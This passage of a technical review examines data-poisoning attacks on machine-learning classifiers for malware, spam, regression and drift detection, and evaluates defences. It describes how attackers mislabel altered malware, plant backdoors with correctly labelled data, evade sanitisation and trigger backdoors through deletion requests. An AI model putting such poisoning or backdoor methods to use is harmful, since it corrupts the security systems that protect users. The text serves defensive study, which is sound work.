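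The researchers used 40% of a balanced collection of Windows files to train the defender's classifier, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% for the final test. The classifier used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The attacker trained a surrogate model on public data and never queried the defender's classifier, so less exact outputs, rate limits and probe detection would not have stopped this attack.

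The attacker started with 1,400 malicious files and inserted material from harmless programs in ways designed to keep the malware working. Some of the material went into the import table, which lists the library functions a program uses, and some was added as whole sections of the file. The researchers then added altered files to the defender's training data with the label "benign" and retrained the classifier. The table shows how the retrained classifier performed on the test files.

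| Insertions per file | Poison in training data | Recall | False positive rate | AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.678 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 | 0.701 |
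| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

The smallest amount of poisoned data, which was also the most lightly altered, did by far the most damage. Performance stayed stable when the altered files were correctly labelled, though the paper does not give those figures.

Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files do more harm because they lie closer to the decision boundary. But the alterations may not have mattered much. Two import insertions got only 2.9% of malicious files past the surrogate, or about 40 files at most, which is too few to make up 2.85% of a training set of several thousand. Most of the poison was therefore probably malware that the surrogate had missed from the start. If so, the damage came mainly from mislabelling almost ordinary malware, and an attacker who could get files mislabelled would need little skill to repeat it.

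### How much of the loss is calibration

The other columns suggest that recall fell because the classifier's threshold rose, rather than because it forgot what malware looks like. The threshold, the score above which the classifier calls a file malware, rose from 0.597 to 0.794. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the poisoned classifier missed 140 instead of 53. Out of 1,000 harmless files, it wrongly flagged 9 instead of 32. Raising the threshold of an unpoisoned classifier would also make it miss more malware and flag fewer harmless files.

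The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell only from 99.22% to 99.18%. The classifier still ranked files almost as well as before, so a lower threshold would probably restore most of the lost recall. All six classifiers' results also fit a single trade-off fairly well, with recall rising steadily from 86.0% to 94.7% as the false positive rate rises from 0.9% to 3.2%.

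This evidence is not conclusive. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, so it can hide a loss at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. Measuring that loss would require each classifier's recall at the same false positive rate, which the paper does not report.

The change may come from how the pipeline sets its threshold. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If they measured that rate on the poisoned training data, mislabelled malware with high scores would have counted as false positives. The threshold would then have had to rise to keep the rate at 0.5%, which would let more malware through. In that case, the defender could repair much of the damage by setting the threshold on clean, independently labelled files.

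### What the agreement filter caught

The filter consists of three LightGBM models. One uses the distribution of a file's bytes, one uses its content (such as text strings and libraries), and one uses its structure. The pipeline adds a file to the training data automatically only if all three models give it the same label. Otherwise it leaves the file unlabelled, and an analyst can examine it.

The researchers report that the filter stopped 95.6% of the poison and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model did nearly all the work:

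| Model | Ordinary malware detected | Heavily altered poison stopped | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte distribution | 94.4% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Content | 89.2% | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| Structure | 93.3% | 94.2% | 4.8% |

The inserted material fooled the byte and content models most of the time but did not affect the structural model. Adding the byte and content models to the structural one raised the share of poison stopped by only 1.4 percentage points, and the byte model wrongly flagged more than one in six harmless files. A defender facing this attack would do better with the structural model alone. One of the other models might matter more against a different attack, which is the usual argument for keeping several.

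The 95.6% filter rate applies only to files with eight insertions of each kind, which lowered recall by less than two percentage points. The paper gives no rate for the files with two import insertions, which lowered recall by almost nine points. That rate could be higher, because these files resemble ordinary malware, which all three models detect well, or lower, because most of them had probably evaded the surrogate unaltered and may be hard for any model to detect. The study also did not retrain the classifier on the files that passed the filter, so it does not show how much recall the filter would have preserved.

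Holding back 15.5% of clean data is a substantial drawback. A pipeline that received 100,000 clean files a day would have 15,500 to discard or review. Discarding them would also weaken retraining, because models' predictions differ most on unfamiliar files, which are the ones retraining is meant to cover.

All three models were trained on the same collection of files by the same method, so they may make the same mistakes. A model trained on hidden features could provide a more independent check. Under data nullification, no filter can separate the samples, because their features don't distinguish them.

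### Poison that passes as ordinary data

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before training, usually those that look unusual for their label. One common version, the sphere defence, discards any sample too far from the centre of its class. Attackers can respond by keeping their samples inside the sphere. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes two earlier attacks designed to do this by searching for the most damaging points within the region a defence accepts.

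Sanitisation can work very well against an attack the defender already knows. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack that blends real samples of one class and gives the result the other class's label. The blends cluster tightly near the centre of the class they came from. One of the paper's defences flags samples unusually close to their neighbours, and another uses the distance from that centre. Both identified the poison perfectly on two image datasets.

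The first of these rules flags samples that are too similar to each other, whereas the sphere defence flags samples that are too different from the rest. An attacker who avoids one may be caught by the other, but using both discards more legitimate data. In a spam filter's training data, the first rule would probably also flag many newsletters and receipts, as Blacklight might.

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested sanitisation on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use, and tries to avoid detection in general. The attacker chooses poison by balancing how much it increases the model's errors against how inconspicuous each point is. Inconspicuous points do less damage individually, so the attacker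 uses more of them.

The attack got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one. One reason may be that most of these defences require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned. TRIM, for example, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the subset of samples with the smallest errors. It discards good data if the defender overestimates the share of poison, and keeps some of the poison if they underestimate it.

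The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, does not need that estimate. It rejects samples based on how uncertain the model is about its predictions, and it did better than the older defences when the attack was stealthy and used a lot of poison. These results are for regression, and the attacker knew more than someone with black-box access would, but they are still a reason not to rely on a sanitisation method that its developers tested only with poison that was easy to spot.

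### Poisoning the drift detector

When a drift detector selects the samples that people inspect, poisoned data can affect the detector as well as the classifier. Yang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that, like the one Severi and colleagues designed, works with correctly labelled training data. An analyst inspected the 500 samples that the detector ranked as most unusual, out of roughly 4,000 to 6,000 in the month tested. To succeed, malware carrying the trigger had to evade the classifier and stay out of those 500.

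More poison sometimes made the attack less successful. According to the researchers, this happens because CADE, one of the two detectors, must be able to reconstruct each sample from its compressed form, so it has to keep the poison samples distinguishable. The space near the centre of the benign class is too small for that, so as poison accumulates, the detector learns to place samples with the trigger further out, where they look unusual and attract inspection. The other detector, Transcendent, showed a similar effect when it used the same compressed representation.

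This is encouraging for defenders who combine a classifier with a separately designed detector, but an attacker could respond by sending less poisoned data. The attacker in these tests knew a random 10% of the defender's training data and used surrogate models, again without querying the defender's classifier.

Detectors that track a classifier's errors may react unpredictably to poisoning, which would make their alarm counts a poor guide to whether someone had poisoned a data stream. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned a stream of data from internet-connected devices by mislabelling it, and counted the alarms from a detector called EDDM. With one type of decision tree, EDDM raised 13 alarms when no labels were wrong, 13 when 40% were wrong and 10 when all were wrong. With a different classifier, the counts were 0, 15 and 10.

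These figures are weak evidence about detectors in general, because some of the classifiers seem to have learned nothing. Before any poisoning, the tree had 94.2% accuracy and 88.8% precision. A program that always chose a class making up 94.2% of the data would get almost exactly those scores. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* argues that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from drift an attacker has faked, and proposes a trainable detector that was robust in its experiments. A defender could also ask people to label some of the samples behind each alarm, as Predict-Detect does.

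### Testing new data against a trusted set

A defender can judge a training sample by its effect on the model. They train one model with the sample and one without it, then compare the two on a trusted set of examples that people have labelled carefully. If the sample makes the model worse, the pipeline rejects it. Nelson and colleagues tried this on the SpamBayes spam filter and called it Reject On Negative Impact. It caught the broad attack messages full of ordinary words, but not messages aimed at blocking one particular email, because the trusted set contained nothing like that email.

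Testing samples one at a time can miss poisoned samples that have a noticeable effect only in large numbers. In the earlier spam filter example, 100 mislabelled messages together lowered a word's log ratio by 1.00, but the first lowered it by only about 0.02, which would rarely change a verdict in the trusted set. Testing all 100 together would reveal the effect, so the pipeline should test samples in groups, such as everything from one source in one week. Group tests also need far less retraining than testing each sample separately.

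A related method, DUTI, uses the trusted set to find the training samples that contribute most to the model's errors. The defender can then send those samples to an analyst first. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues include DUTI among the defences against poisoning in regression.

An attack on a single decision may need very few wrong labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to misclassify a chosen test sample while fitting all the other labels. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among thousands was enough to allow the answer 4. They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known, so their tool calculates upper and lower bounds instead.

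The two-label result shows only that some linear classifier could fit the altered data and change its answer, not that a normally trained one would. It still illustrates why a classifier with a good average on a trusted set may be wrong about a particular email or program. Defenders can add to that set the senders, programs or customers they most need to protect. They also need to keep adding recent samples, or models suited to last year's traffic will have an advantage in the test.

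### Comparing the new model with the old one

Before release, the defender can run the new model alongside the old one and compare their recall at the chosen threshold. In the gray-box malware experiment, this would have exposed the problem. The poisoned classifier would have passed a check of AUC alone, and would have looked like an improvement in a check of false positives alone. With 500 malicious files in the trusted set, it would have missed about 70, compared with 26 for the old one, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The defender should also compare recall at an equal false positive rate, to see whether the model needs a new threshold or new training data.

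The test set also has to contain altered samples, because the ordinary F1 score did not show the damage in Košťál and Jureček's experiments. A hidden backdoor is even harder to test for, because the defender does not know what the trigger looks like.

The defender can also have people examine some of the recent traffic that the old model blocked but the new one accepts. These samples should include any attacks that successful poisoning lets through, along with the old model's corrected false alarms. This check misses attacks that haven't been sent yet, so a spammer who starts a campaign only after the new model's release would escape it.

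### Rolling back

If a poisoned model is already in use, the quickest repair is to restore an earlier version. This works only if the defender kept that version and knows that it predates the poison. After a gradual attack, such as the one on the network anomaly detector, the last clean version may not be obvious.

The old model also fits current traffic less well. Chen and colleagues' classifier lost 0.23 in F1 over six months, so going back that far could do more harm than mild poisoning, especially if a new threshold would repair most of the poisoning damage. Rolling back also makes anything the attacker learned by probing the old version useful again. A backdoor is a stronger reason to roll back, since it gives the attacker reliable access whenever they want it.

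Rolling back the model does not remove the poison from the training data. The next retraining will bring back its effects unless the defender also rolls back the data or finds and removes the poisoned examples.

### Finding and removing the poison

Poison samples are much easier to find when the defender has recorded where the training data came from. Once an analyst has confirmed a few, the defender can remove everything that came from the same accounts, or through the same labelling route over the same period. Without such records, the defender can trace a wrong prediction back to the training samples that led to it. Influence functions estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) proposes using them to find poison and remove its effects.

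Finding most of the poison may not be enough. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained from scratch without the manipulated samples they had identified. The harmful effects remained even when they had identified 80% of those samples, leaving only about 0.2% of the original data poisoned. Retraining without the named records is the ideal response to a privacy request, because only those records have to go, but after poisoning the new model can learn the same harmful behaviour from the samples nobody found.

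Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, removing their effect from a filter that counts words is simple. In the spam example, subtracting the 100 mislabelled messages from the counts restores the original log ratio exactly. Defenders can also retrain many malware classifiers based on decision trees from scratch with little computation. Retraining a large neural network takes too much computation, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular samples from a trained network.

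### Unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models under favourable conditions, with every poisoned sample identified. The poison lowered general accuracy, caused particular errors or planted a backdoor. No method could undo all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and each method's success depended on the task.

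The researchers also devised a sensitive test of whether any trace of the poison remains. They add a small random noise pattern $\xi$, with standard deviation $\epsilon$, to some training samples and keep a record of each pattern. After unlearning, they calculate the gradient $g$, which shows how the model's error on the original sample would change with each input value, and compare it with the recorded noise:

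$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

If the model retains nothing of the noise, $I$ averages zero over the samples. An average clearly above zero means the supposedly forgotten samples still influence the model. The noise has little effect on accuracy, so a defender could plant such samples to check an unlearning method before relying on it.

Other results are more favourable but vary widely. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods on image classifiers, tested them on 2,500 and 5,000 wrongly labelled samples. One method that worked with the smaller number could not maintain the classifier's accuracy with the larger. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parts of a network that matter most to the identified poison. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, it removed a simple backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poison. In *Potion*,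 Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy it caused from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Unlearning can sometimes succeed where retraining on incompletely cleaned data fails, but Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining. Their experiments and the *MUBox* comparison used images or language, so a malware or spam team would have to repeat the tests on its own models.

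Deleting training data can itself trigger an attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes two kinds of correctly labelled samples, some that plant a backdoor and others that keep it inactive. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the second kind, which activates the backdoor. Operators who honour deletion requests should therefore repeat their release tests afterwards.

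### Recovery through further retraining

A defender who cannot find the poison can keep retraining on new, correctly labelled data and wait for the poison to lose its influence. In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) measured how long this takes. They trained Android malware classifiers on apps from 2014, with 2% to 16% of the apps mislabelled, and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Every month, they obtained correct labels for the 2% to 16% of new apps the classifier was least certain about, and retrained it.

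The researchers counted a classifier as recovered in the first month when its F1 score came within 0.02 of the score of an identical, unpoisoned classifier. They defined the recovery rate as the share of months from then on in which the score was that close. They compared Drebin's features, which list an app's individual components, with MaMaDroid's, which summarise the app's behaviour more abstractly. Each cell gives the month of recovery, with the recovery rate in brackets.

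| Features | New apps labelled | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 8% poisoned | 16% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMaDroid | 2% | 9 (75%) | 11 (64%) | 19 (83%) | 21 (75%) |
| MaMaDroid | 4% | 9 (88%) | 11 (64%) | 11 (71%) | 22 (67%) |
| MaMaDroid | 8% | 2 (74%) | 7 (50%) | 14 (64%) | 24 (100%) |
| MaMaDroid | 16% | 3 (73%) | 12 (85%) | 16 (89%) | 21 (75%) |
| Drebin | 2% | 9 (62%) | 16 (44%) | 21 (50%) | over 24 |
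| Drebin | 4% | 8 (82%) | 12 (62%) | 19 (33%) | over 24 |
| Drebin | 8% | 7 (78%) | 8 (71%) | 14 (64%) | over 24 |
| Drebin | 16% | 4 (86%) | 10 (80%) | 14 (82%) | 19 (67%) |

Even the lightest poisoning usually took most of a year to wear off, and with 16% of the apps poisoned, the Drebin classifier recovered within the two years only at the highest labelling rate. (The 100% for MaMaDroid covers only the last month of the test.) With 8% poisoned, doubling Drebin's labelling rate from 8% to 16% did not speed up recovery, though it made the recovery more stable. The dataset averages about 3,600 apps a month, so doubling the rate would require about 290 more expert labels every month.

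Drebin was more accurate than MaMaDroid in 96.5% of the comparisons, but MaMaDroid recovered better in eight of the sixteen settings, and results in the other eight were mixed. A defender who chooses features only for their accuracy may therefore get a classifier that takes longer to repair.

A later study, *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024), extended the test period to four years and compared three types of classifier. With a looser margin of 0.05, recovery took nine months on average and the recovery rate averaged 70%. After first recovering, a classifier was outside the margin again in about three months out of ten.

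Both studies poisoned the training labels once, at the start, and every label added later was correct. An attacker who is still probing the classifier could add more poison at each retraining, in which case waiting might not help at all. McFadden and colleagues list poisoning that takes account of time as an open question.
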